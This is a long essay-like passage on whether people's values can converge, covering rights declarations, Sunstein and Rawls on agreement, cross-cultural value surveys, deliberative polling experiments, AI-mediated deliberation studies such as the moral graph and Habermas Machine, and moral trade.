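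The association has since changed its position. In 1999 its members voted for a declaration that commits anthropologists to protecting human rights. In a 2020 statement, it said that these rights exist whether or not any law recognises them, and that no jurisdiction should impose its interpretation of them on another. It is hard to hold both views firmly, because if rights don't depend on law, some jurisdictions have presumably got them wrong.

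### Agreeing on cases and agreeing on principles

Maritain's remark doesn't explain how people can agree without sharing reasons, or how much such agreement can achieve. Two later theories explain both, but they reach opposite conclusions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described *incompletely theorised agreements* in a 1995 article of that name. He was thinking mostly of judges. Suppose three judges agree that a factory must pay for poisoning a river. One thinks pollution lowers people's welfare, another thinks it violates the neighbours' rights, and the third thinks God entrusted the river to our care. They can write a joint judgment that people who poison a shared river must pay for the damage, and leave out their deeper reasons. When people disagree about theory, Sunstein recommends that they try to agree on the particular case. He also recognised the reverse, common in constitutions,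 where people accept an abstract principle and leave open what it requires. For example, nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder.

An agreement of the first kind gives clear direction, since the factory has to pay, and judges can extend it by analogy to other factories. But it gives no direction when the judges' theories support different verdicts. If a factory kills fish that nobody eats or looks at, the first judge may see no harm and the third will see a serious one. Their joint judgment can't settle this case because they deliberately left out the reasons that could settle it.

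In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described a more systematic kind of agreement, which he called an *overlapping consensus*. Citizens with different religions and philosophies all endorse the same principles of justice for their political institutions, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. They would keep to these principles even if their side became dominant. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, in which each side tolerates the other only until it is strong enough to win, as Catholics and Protestants might have done in the sixteenth century.

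Sunstein's judges agree on particular cases, whereas Rawls starts from more abstract ideas that he thinks are implicit in a democratic culture, such as the idea that society is a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. From these he derives principles that can decide cases nobody has considered yet, so they give much more direction than a set of judgments about rivers. But this approach requires people to agree on more, and Rawls seeks agreement only among doctrines he regards as reasonable, which excludes those that reject free and equal citizenship.

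Rawls's theory was meant for one democratic society, and it covers less when applied to the world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he took Articles 3 to 18 of the Declaration to illustrate human rights proper. He thought the claim in Article 1 that everyone is born free and equal in dignity was closer to a liberal aspiration, and that rights to social security and equal pay presupposed particular kinds of institutions.

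Both theories resemble Sen's intersection ordering, since they keep what several sets of reasons support. Maritain's story is closer to Sunstein's theory, because the people in it share only a list of rights. To tell whether the governments of 1948 had an overlapping consensus, we would need to know which of them would have kept to the list once they could safely ignore it, and several violated it within a few years.

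### Whether the words mean the same thing

Governments that endorse the same list of rights might not mean the same thing by it. Alasdair MacIntyre, who called natural rights fictions in *After Virtue* (1981), complained that the UN gave no good reasons for its assertions. A critic could go further and argue that reasons help to fix what words mean, so two governments that defend "freedom" on incompatible grounds may have agreed only on the word. The UNESCO Courier reports that the art historian Herbert Read made much the same point in his reply to UNESCO's survey. He thought words such as "rights" could not cross borders without ambiguity and misunderstanding.

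The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu noted that early translators of Western political philosophy struggled to find a Chinese equivalent for "rights", and that the term they eventually adopted literally means "power and interest". But he also noted that Chinese thinkers had held for more than two thousand years that people could overthrow a ruler who did not govern for their welfare. Sharing a word, or lacking one, therefore doesn't show whether people agree. To find out, we have to ask what each person would do in particular cases.

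### Pizza, seafood and tasty food

Someone on an online forum has suggested that abstract agreement can be real. In the example, one person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that he doesn't want it to exist anywhere, and another feels the opposite. Their ideal worlds are incompatible, but at a more general level, both want tasty food. Perhaps, the argument goes, most people's wishes become the same at a high enough level of abstraction, where everyone wants something like human flourishing. A rough mathematical reason to expect this is that a more abstract description has fewer terms, so many different specific wishes must share the same general description.

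The objection is that people must turn an abstract wish back into a specific one before they can act on it. If we sort all possible worlds into "good" and "bad", everybody prefers the good ones, but people disagree about which worlds those are, so they will still work against each other. A description with fewer terms is therefore easier to agree on but gives less guidance about what to do.

Defenders of the argument reply that the useful abstractions are not arbitrary in this way. Whether two stars orbit each other doesn't depend on how we feel about them, and "food" also refers to something real. That may be true, but people who agree completely about what food is can still want to eat different things.

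"Both want tasty food" is also ambiguous. It may mean that each wants to eat what he himself finds tasty. Then their wishes fit the same description but are for different things, as when two runners each want to win the same race. Or it may mean that both want everyone to eat what they find tasty. That is a single shared wish, but it requires each to care whether the other enjoys his food. A man who wants all seafood gone may not care about that, and describing his wish more abstractly doesn't make him care.

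Agreement that one abstract category is better than another can still be real. It is real when everyone prefers each specific option in the first to each specific option in the second. Suppose the town's restaurant can serve only pizza, only seafood, both or nothing. The pizza lover ranks these pizza, both, seafood, nothing, and the seafood lover ranks them seafood, both, pizza, nothing. Each prefers every menu with food to the one without, so they agree that food is better than no food, but this doesn't settle which menu to serve. The abstract preference only summarises comparisons they already agreed on.

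One critic on the forum imagined making such an agreement with a flatworm. They might both prefer the present world to various disasters, but he wouldn't stop trying to improve the world just because the worm liked it as it was.

### The freedom to change religion

Article 18 of the Declaration gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including "freedom to change his religion or belief". Saudi Arabia opposed that clause during the drafting. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *183rd plenary meeting* (1948), Egypt's delegate praises the Declaration's high ideals. Egypt voted for it, but he had reservations about the clause because he feared it would encourage foreign missionaries. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended the clause on Islamic grounds, arguing that a religion that seeks converts has to let people convert.

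Khan supported the clause for reasons drawn from his own faith, which is the kind of argument Rawls hoped for. Egypt's vote shows only that its government preferred the whole text to no text.

At a more general level, nearly everyone can accept the principle that people should be free to live by their religion. Suppose Ana and Ben both accept it. Ana is thinking of individuals who choose what to believe, and Ben of communities that want to keep the faith of their ancestors. They might apply the principle as follows.

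| Case | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest a family for praying at home | Violation | Violation |
| A militia forces a village to convert | Violation | Violation |
| The state refuses to register a man's change of religion | Violation | No violation |
| The state bans foreign missionaries | Violation | No violation |

Ana and Ben really agree on the first two cases, but on the other two they agree only on the wording. Their agreement is still useful, because governments do arrest people for praying and militias do force people to convert, and Ana and Ben can campaign against both without discussing their reasons.

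If a court had to satisfy both Ana and Ben, Sunstein would advise it to decide the first two cases and say as little as possible about the rest. Rawls can decide the third, because he thinks free citizens keep the same rights and duties when their beliefs change. His example is Saul of Tarsus, who remained the same person in public law after he became the apostle Paul on the road to Damascus. But this decides the case in Ana's favour by assuming that the state should treat people as individuals who may revise their faith, and Ben disputes that assumption.

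Reflection might reduce the disagreement if Ben opposes missionaries because he believes they buy converts with food and schooling, but probably not if he wants the community to stay together for its own sake.

Governments faced the same difficulty when they turned the Declaration into a treaty. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights protects the freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion and forbids coercion that would impair this freedom, but it doesn't mention changing religion. The text was therefore vaguer than the Declaration about conversion, which governments disputed, although it was firmer about coercion, which most of them agreed to forbid.

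### What people in different societies value

Studies of actual values suggest how much agreement there might be to summarise. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. The researchers searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for passages in which people judged such behaviour good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed that the thief didn't fear the owner.

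The accounts mentioned most of the seven in most of the societies, but not all seven in every society. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry (2024) reported a similar pattern in *Moral Universals*, which used software to count morally relevant words in accounts of another 196 societies. Counting words covers far more text than having someone read each passage, but it is weaker evidence of approval.

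Much of this near-unanimity is like the agreement about tasty food. Two tribes at war may both think it good to help one's group, and each will do so by attacking the other. The findings also don't rank the seven against one another. Helping relatives and fairness are both on the list, but societies that approve of both can have very different expectations of an official who has to choose between giving his nephew a job and treating the applicants fairly.

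On more contested questions, societies appear to be moving apart. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. Differences between countries grew, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world. Within regions, however, countries' values became more alike. The data do not include the survey's eighth wave, which began in 2024.

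Countries can diverge in this sense even while changing in the same direction. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 20 per cent to 80 in one country and from 10 per cent to 30 in another. The gap grows from 10 points to 50. In an earlier study, Sjoerd Beugelsdijk, Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn (2015) compared generations and found that younger people were on average more individualistic and less accepting of hierarchy than older ones, while the differences between countries stayed much the same. Such a common trend might reflect shared reasons, or just rising incomes.

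All these studies measure actual values, not idealised ones. The anthropologists recorded what people praised and blamed, and the survey's respondents answered on the spot. Schooling and access to information spread widely between 1981 and 2022 without bringing values together worldwide, but this is weak evidence of what Ana and Ben would think after unlimited reflection. The same is true of the agreement that Curry and his colleagues found. People in most societies may approve of deferring to superiors partly because their superiors taught them to, and some of them might stop approving if they thought about that.

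## Experiments on what deliberation does to disagreement

Surveys record opinions that people may have barely considered. Researchers can't give people unlimited reflection, but they can give them some information, time and discussion, and see how their opinions change. If this limited idealisation usually brought people's rankings closer together, we would have some reason to expect further idealisation to do the same.

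In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite its members to meet for a weekend. The participants read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree. They then answer the survey again in private. Nobody asks them to reach a joint decision, so they feel less pressure to go along with the group.

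### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Deliberation may make people's disagreements more orderly even when it doesn't end them. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) looked at whether deliberation brings people's rankings closer to being *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if we can place the options on one line so that each person has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

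The table shows how Ana, Ben and Chi might have ranked three worlds before and after talking to one another.

| | Before (best to worst) | After (best to worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | L, H, T | L, H, T |
| Ben | T, L, H | T, H, L |
| Chi | H, T, L | H, T, L |

Before the discussion, the three have the rankings from the earlier example, in which majority preferences form a circle. Then they start to think of the choice as one between liberty and tradition, with L at one end of a line, T at the other, and H in the middle because curing a disease favours neither. Ana's and Chi's rankings already fit this line. Ben's doesn't, because he puts T first but ranks L, at the opposite end, above H. Once he sees the choice this way, he moves H above L. Nobody's favourite has changed, but H now beats both L and T by two votes to one.

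The same thing happens with any odd number of voters. If we line them up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Against any option to its right, it gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone to their left, which is a majority, and the same reasoning applies to options on its left.

But the intersection ordering still doesn't rank any pair of these worlds, because Ana, Ben and Chi don't all agree about any pair, before or after they talk. Single-peaked rankings therefore help the procedural answer, since a vote now has a winner, but they don't help the agreement answer or give Ana a new reason to think that H is better than L.

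To see whether real people behave like Ben, List and colleagues used nine deliberative polls, in which between 132 and 343 people ranked options on 13 issues in Texas, Connecticut, Britain and Australia. For each issue they calculated the largest share of the sample whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. On average this share rose by 10 percentage points after deliberation. It rose by 14 points on issues the public had hardly discussed, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity, but barely changed on three that people had already argued about for years, including the British monarchy.

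The share of single-peaked rankings rose most in New Haven, from 52 to 80 per cent. Participants there considered whether towns should share their property taxes, and the four options had a natural order: full local control, voluntary sharing, state incentives to share and a state requirement to share. Half the participants discussed taxes first and the other half began with the local airport. In each half, most or all of the rise came during the discussion of taxes, so it is unlikely that something they read before the weekend caused it.

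Agreement about the best option fell on nine of the 13 issues. List and colleagues measured it as the chance that two people picked at random have the same favourite. In one of the Texas polls, 69 per cent of those with a favourite initially wanted new wind or solar plants. After the weekend, 51 per cent preferred energy conservation and 29 per cent wind or solar.

In the same Texas poll, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single favourite beforehand, compared with 224 afterwards. Someone without a single favourite can't have a single-peaked ranking, so part of the rise in single-peaked rankings may only mean that more people had made up their minds. Among those who had a favourite, the share with single-peaked rankings fell from 63 per cent to 58. But an increase in people with a favourite can't explain the New Haven result, because there the share among those with a favourite rose from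 57 per cent to 82.

List and colleagues think the participants were learning, not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. The half who knew most at the end moved towards single-peakedness by 15 points on average, and the other half by 5. But the better-informed half may have been more interested in politics from the start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

It also matters who chooses the line. Ben might complain that placing tradition opposite liberty already describes the choice in Ana's terms. And a single line is much easier to find for four tax policies than for whole worlds, which differ in many ways at once.

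### A weekend in Dallas

Americans who support different parties are a harder test, since they disagree strongly about issues they have heard about for years. In September 2019, researchers brought 523 registered voters from a nationally representative panel to a hotel in Dallas for a weekend event called America in One Room. A control group of 844 people from the same panel answered the same questions without taking part. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that Republicans and Democrats held strongly opposed views on 26 of the 47 proposals. After the event, their average positions were significantly closer on 20 of the 26. (Persuasion's popular account, *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, gives the figure as all 26.) Republican support for the harshest immigration proposals shifted by as much as 40 points, as did Democratic support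 for the most ambitious plans to redistribute wealth, while the control group's views hardly changed.

The definition of "closer" also varies. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, count it as depolarisation if two opposed parties end up on the same side of an issue, even if the gap between them has grown. On a scale from 0 to 10, a move from 4 to 6 by Republicans and from 7 to 10 by Democrats would qualify, although it widens the gap from 3 points to 4. This definition is reasonable for deciding whether a proposal should pass, but less so for judging whether people's preferences are converging.

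Many researchers would have expected the parties to move apart. In *group polarisation*, people who lean the same way lean further after talking to one another, partly because they hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about sixty Coloradans into small groups of either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs. After the groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberals' private answers had generally become more liberal and the conservatives' more conservative.

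The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the groups in Dallas were mixed and the briefing materials covered both sides. The effect of discussion depends on who takes part. This is a problem for any theory that idealises people by letting them talk longer. Under CEV, for example, what people would want if they had grown up together could depend on whom they grew up with.

Giving people information without discussion might avoid the problem, but Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers have separated the parts of a deliberative poll, people who received only information showed little or no change. They also warn that facts alone may harden partisans' views, although Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for this on dozens of issues and hardly ever found it. If Railton's fully informed counterpart resembles these participants, it would matter whether he had discussed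 the information with people who disagreed with him.

### What was left ten months later

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after Dallas. They used the 26 disputed proposals to score everyone from most liberal to most conservative. The participants had moved much of the way back to where they started, and a comparison with the control group suggested that the effect on their policy views had not lasted.

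A year after the weekend, however, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants and by 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this effect on voting to greater political engagement, which they think helped people connect their opinions to their votes. PolicyEd (2022) likewise describes more moderate attitudes as a short-run effect and more civic engagement as a long-run one.

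Later polls have sometimes had longer-lasting effects on opinion. In one about democratic reform, the share of Republicans who supported online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 per cent over the weekend, and was 38 per cent three months later.

Under the ordering by paths of reflection, a comparison counts only if a person eventually makes it and never gives it up. Most of the changes in Dallas appear to fail that test. But the participants went home to a bitter election campaign, their usual friends and their usual news. If Mira accepts an argument in September and forgets it by July, she hasn't rejected it on reflection. Fishkin and colleagues understandably think we should consult the opinions people held at the end of the weekend.

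The participants may instead have liked their new acquaintances and briefly adopted more agreeable opinions, which would explain the figures equally well. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by inviting the same people to a second weekend with different companions. People who had only forgotten the arguments should return to roughly the views they held at the end of the first weekend. If they moved towards their new companions' views instead, the views from the first weekend would deserve much less weight.

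### Pennsylvania in 2025

In June 2025 the organisers held a similar event in Philadelphia for 175 Pennsylvania voters, with a control group of 502. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) gives the percentage of each party that supported each proposal before and after the event. The table shows six of the proposals and the gap between the parties, calculated from those percentages.

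| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Taiwan military support if China invades | 42 → 72 | 30 → 69 | 12 → 3 |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can | 71 → 93 | 95 → 97 | 24 → 4 |
| Fund community land trusts for cheap housing | 54 → 44 | 81 → 55 | 27 → 11 |
| Fund a savings bond for each newborn | 32 → 18 | 57 → 50 | 25 → 32 |
| Grant more visas to low-skilled workers | 9 → 29 | 41 → 69 | 32 → 40 |
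| Help rural hospitals hire staff | 83 → 72 | 89 → 97 | 6 → 25 |

The first three gaps shrank and the last three grew. On visas, both parties became more favourable but Democrats moved further, as in the example of two countries whose acceptance of divorce rose at different rates. On rural hospitals, the parties moved in opposite directions, although nearly everyone had supported the grants at first.

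That last case is a warning for the agreement answer. Before the weekend, a poll would have found that Pennsylvanians of both parties wanted grants for rural hospitals. Discussing what the grants would cost and whether they would work made the issue partisan. The initial agreement may have been partly spurious, because some people hadn't yet noticed that they cared about different things.

The lab's summary covers changes among the participants but not in the control group, so we can't tell from these figures how much of each change the weekend caused. The samples are also fairly small once divided by party.

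Small samples will limit later polls too. In October 2025 the lab held a poll on rules for AI systems that make decisions about people's jobs, health care and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. In a random sample of 52, chance alone can shift a percentage by about 14 points either way. According to Stanford CDDRL's *NextGen Roundtable*, the lab also helped run an event in 2026, before the midterm elections, that asked participants to deliberate about policy rather than debate it.

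The weekend in Philadelphia changed how participants saw their opponents. The share who said they respected the view of people who strongly disagreed with them rose from 72 to 91 per cent. The share who thought those people had good reasons for their view, but that the reasons against it were better, rose from 30 to 45 per cent. This is close to the position of Ana and Ben, who understand each other perfectly well and still rank L and T differently.

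### Asking which values are wiser

A deliberative poll measures what people think after deliberating, and someone then has to decide whether their views have improved. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked the participants to make that judgment. To find out which values should guide a chatbot, they built a *moral graph*, a map of values in which arrows lead from less wise values to wiser ones. Their study comes closer than the other experiments in this section to measuring a direction of improvement.

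The participants were 500 Americans, recruited through an online service and matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask, such as what a Christian girl should do if she is considering an abortion. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what to pay attention to when answering.

The interview was meant to elicit values rather than slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria for choosing that people care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend will check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion expresses a value. GPT-4 wrote each participant's criteria on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card might describe helping the girl make her own decision,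 and another might describe helping her find older people whose experience could guide her. Ana would probably have written the first and Ben the second.

After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values. GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who stopped choosing by one value and began choosing by another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value either made clear what had really mattered about the old one or balanced it against something else important, so that the person no longer needed the old one in that context. If most of a story's readers said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. One of the resulting 100 arrows leads from giving users a list of different viewpoints to helping them express what they themselves think.

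To find the best values for a context, the study used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links to them. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that many others link to. Similarly, if one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A, then D also gets some credit for the vote that A received. Under PageRank, "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top as more people took part. In a count of direct votes, it slipped slightly.

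Participants liked the process. After seeing where their own value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair, including people whose value others had judged less wise.

To draw one of these arrows, a participant only had to recognise one change of mind as a gain, not describe a perfect set of values. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast this with CEV, which they think treats people as black boxes whose wishes a machine must guess. The moral graph relies on judgements that people have made, and anyone can inspect it.

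### How much the arrows prove

Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the graph, and they ignored its arrows when they calculated the results. They take the lack of cycles as a sign that Americans agree about which values are wiser, even on abortion. But 85 values make 3,570 pairs, and 100 arrows cover less than 3 per cent of them, so there are few places where a cycle could appear.

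The arrows are also based on few judgements. If 500 people read three stories each, they gave 1,500 answers, or at most 15 per arrow on average, and a vote of eight to seven would have been enough to draw an arrow.

The stories themselves are a bigger worry. GPT-4 picked pairs of values that might be better and worse versions of each other, and its instructions were to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A skilled writer could probably do that in either direction, describing a man who stops telling people what to do and learns to trust their choices, or one who stops flattering people's choices and learns to offer guidance. If the model mostly wrote stories in the direction it preferred, and readers mostly agreed with whatever they read, the lack of cycles in the graph would come from the model's consistency rather than people's.

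Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people and call for more work on this. A fairly easy test would be to write equally good stories for a change from one value to another and for the reverse, then show each participant one of the two at random. If most participants in both groups approved of the change they read about, the arrow between the two values would not be evidence that one is wiser.

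The method also reduces conflict by changing the question. Someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" ends up with a card about how to talk to a frightened girl. Klingefjord and colleagues regard the slogan as ideology and think that conflicts between slogans are often illusory. Some are, but the belief that abortion kills a person with a right to life is more than a slogan. Two people who would give the girl the same kind of advice may still want opposite laws, and the graph records only their agreement about the advice.

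In about 4 per cent of cases, they found no value that both sides could accept as wiser, and made no recommendation. They expect some disputes to be struggles over power, and suggest settling those by a vote or by giving different groups different chatbots. They also don't know whether people in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates would draw the same arrows. When they published the paper, they were training a chatbot on a larger graph to see whether people would prefer to use it.

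### Agreeing on a statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a language model as a mediator. Their system is called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as a disputed social policy. The machine drafts a statement for the whole group, the members criticise it, and the machine revises it. The researchers trained the system over several rounds on human responses to write statements that group members would rate highly.

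Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the mediation than before. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not become less divided, so exposure to other views can't explain the result. The machine also gave dissenting views a prominent place in its revised statements, rather than just repeating the majority's view.

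Endorsing a statement is different from changing one's opinion about a policy, and both are different from changing one's values. So people's endorsement of a statement doesn't show that the machine uncovered values they shared. For example, Ana and Ben might both endorse the sentence "Society should protect people's freedom to live by their beliefs and help communities keep their traditions alive" without either having to give up anything.

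Training a machine to win approval can reward sentences like that. Equality by Lot quotes Tessler as saying that the model learned to identify overlap between people's ideas and "was not trained to be persuasive". That makes manipulation less likely, but a vague sentence also overlaps with many people's ideas. The clarity ratings are some evidence that the statements weren't vague, but a better test would be to ask group members to apply their statement to particular cases, as Ana and Ben did with freedom of religion. If people who had endorsed the same statement agreed about such cases no more often than people who hadn't, they would have agreed only on the words.

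The decline in division is stronger evidence than the endorsements, because many participants moved towards a shared view of the question itself. Still, someone can change her mind about a policy without changing her values, because she has learned what the policy would do. She might also be persuaded by a well-written summary that made the group's position look more sensible than it was.

Critics have mostly accepted the results and questioned their importance. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Comparing the two methods gives this argument some support. In Philadelphia, 93 per cent of participants said they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves, and people seem unlikely to learn as much from correcting a draft. *Can AI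 Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that researchers have speculated a great deal about such tools but done relatively little to test whether they work.

### How far a weekend goes towards full idealisation

Even a good deliberative poll falls far short of the conditions that theorists have in mind. On the seven quizzes that List and colleagues used, participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly before deliberating and 67 per cent afterwards, though the questions were fairly simple. A weekend of deliberation improves people's self-knowledge even less. Their conclusions after such short reflection are also weak evidence of what they would conclude after very long reflection.

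The experiments do show, though, that a little more information and discussion doesn't always bring people together, since the parties in Pennsylvania moved apart on rural hospitals. They also show that partisans' opinions can respond to argument, because the participants in Dallas changed more than the control group did.

We could learn more about idealised preferences from these experiments with small changes. At present, they don't separate changes in factual beliefs from changes in values. In Pennsylvania, support for free university tuition fell from 60 to 46 per cent as people discussed its effect on budgets and learned that many poorer students already receive aid. Their values may not have changed. Researchers could also ask, before and after the weekend, whether people would support free tuition if it cost a specified amount and helped a specified number of students. If answers to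 that question stayed the same while support for the proposal itself fell, the weekend would have corrected people's beliefs, as Harsanyi wanted to do for Ron. If both changed, the weekend would have affected what people cared about.

Deliberative polls could also measure how much people's conclusions depend on the path their deliberation takes. In Dallas, the organisers randomly assigned people to about forty groups of 13, gave them all the same materials and kept each group together for the weekend, so the groups differed at the start only by chance. If individual answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 3, the averages of groups that size will have a standard deviation of about 0.8 even if the discussions have no effect. If the final averages differed by much more than that, similar people would have moved in different directions depending on whom they met, which would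 be direct evidence that reflection can lead to several endpoints. If the groups all moved the same way, that would support the idea that reflection has a stable direction at first.

None of these experiments has come close to unanimity among a large and varied group. The highest support in the Pennsylvania summary was 96 per cent, for making sure that everyone who wants to vote can, which leaves about seven dissenters in a room of 175. The participants were also all from one American state, so their discussions can't show whether the differences in values between rich Western countries and the rest of the world would survive deliberation.

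## Trade and compromise between values that stay apart

If discussion never brings Ana and Ben to agree about liberty and tradition, each might still get most of what they want by making a deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, treats such trade as the most likely route to an excellent future. Their standard is much higher than improvement. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and they assume very few futures qualify.

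### Why people may stop agreeing

Nearly everyone thinks that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought argues that people with different values can agree on this because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists think that only pleasure makes a life go well, and preference theorists think that what matters is getting what one wants. Both want to cure diseases, because sick people enjoy less and achieve less, but neither thinks that health is good in itself. With enough technology, hedonists might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people had hardly any preferences. A preference theorist could think that worse than an ordinary life.

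Each side could list improvements in order of priority. Both lists would begin with curing easily curable diseases, followed by ending extreme poverty. Further down, the lists would have less in common, and eventually the two sides would face a choice where pursuing the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other. Ana and Ben face such a choice from the start, because both want to leave today's world but one wants to go to L and the other to T.

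Forethought concedes that the fork could be very far from today's world. But an early step that both sides welcome may still determine which branch remains reachable, as the move from S to L would.

Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Much past agreement came about because mistreated people campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people may one day design digital minds that never complain, whatever their condition.

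### Reflection as a walk

People have reflected very little so far. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. In a footnote to the collected edition of *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill models reflection as a random walk across a plane. The expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart on average.

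In this model, nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose instead that people walk along a line in random steps with a typical size of 1, and at each step also drift a tenth of the way back to a common point because the arguments for it are good. Their typical distance from that point would never exceed about 2.3. Without the pull, it would reach 100 after 10,000 steps. So whether there is even a weak pull matters more than how long people reflect.

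One writer on an online forum put about 75 per cent on the claim that a fair share of all possible minds would end up with roughly the same values as us, partly because he tends to move towards the views of clever people who have thought longer than he has. A commenter replied that conformity could explain the agreement we see. Forethought is more pessimistic about convergence. If there are objective moral truths, they might bring people's beliefs together, but they could also seem so alien that people would avoid learning them, or learn them and not care. If there are no such truths, it is unclear what would make people's beliefs converge.

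Even people who agree on a theory have many details left to settle, which Forethought calls "free parameters". Two classical utilitarians both want as much happiness as possible, but they may disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. If there are 20 such questions, and the two have an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they have only about a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all of them. The procedure for idealising people also has free parameters, as we saw with Carlsmith's many ideal selves.

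This matters more if a wrong answer would lose more of the possible value. If each disagreement lost the other person 1 per cent of that value, the two utilitarians could accept several. Forethought thinks a single disagreement could lose most of it.

Some readers of the paper expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, which would be another way for their values to converge. The paper compares this expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever, since both people may change enormously.

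All of this is a stronger argument against agreement on the best world than against agreement on what counts as an improvement. Ana, Ben and a thousand of their strange descendants could disagree about every candidate for the best world and still rank all of them above ruin.

### Means that stay useful

Kazeev and Phan defend a kind of agreement that may last after scarcity ends. They argue that their minimum standards for AI systems (accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules) are needed to achieve almost any set of goals. They call this "an objectivity of means, not of ends" and compare it to Rawls's primary goods, things such as rights and income that people have reason to want whatever else they want.

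These means stay useful however rich people become, whereas more medicine is no use once everyone is as healthy as they can be. Rich hedonists will still fail if they are wrong about which brains feel pleasure, and rich preference theorists will still fail if they are wrong about what people want. Both also need predictable rules to hold each other to a bargain. So agreement about these means should survive abundance better than agreement about medicine.

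Agreement on accuracy, honesty and rules still doesn't resolve the difference in values. People who all want accurate beliefs may have different goals, and better information may show them sooner that they can't pursue those goals together. Agreement on honesty and rules is also less secure than agreement on accuracy. Kazeev and Phan accept that idealised people might endorse some benevolent deception. A group strong enough to take whatever it wants may have little use for rules that bind it, so the argument works best among people who need one another's cooperation.

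### Trading on a disagreement

Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world is better for it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this kind of exchange *moral trade*. Because Annie and Bob disagree about which problem matters more, each can give up something minor by their own standards for something they consider important.

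A minority can sometimes get much of what it wants through trade. Forethought imagines a multimillionaire who badly wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could acquire most of the coins, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds and could improve it cheaply, a small group that cared a lot could pay them to do so.

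If nobody else minds, a trade like this is a Pareto improvement over not trading. The size of the gains depends on what each side wants. In the table, two groups start with 50 units of resources each. The percentages show how much each group achieves compared with what it would achieve with all 100 units to use as it liked.

| Groups | Without a deal | With a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists who need 1 unit; utilitarians who always want more | 100% and 50% | 100% and 99% |
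| Hedonists and lovers of wisdom, who both always want more | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| The same two groups, with a hybrid good | 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% |

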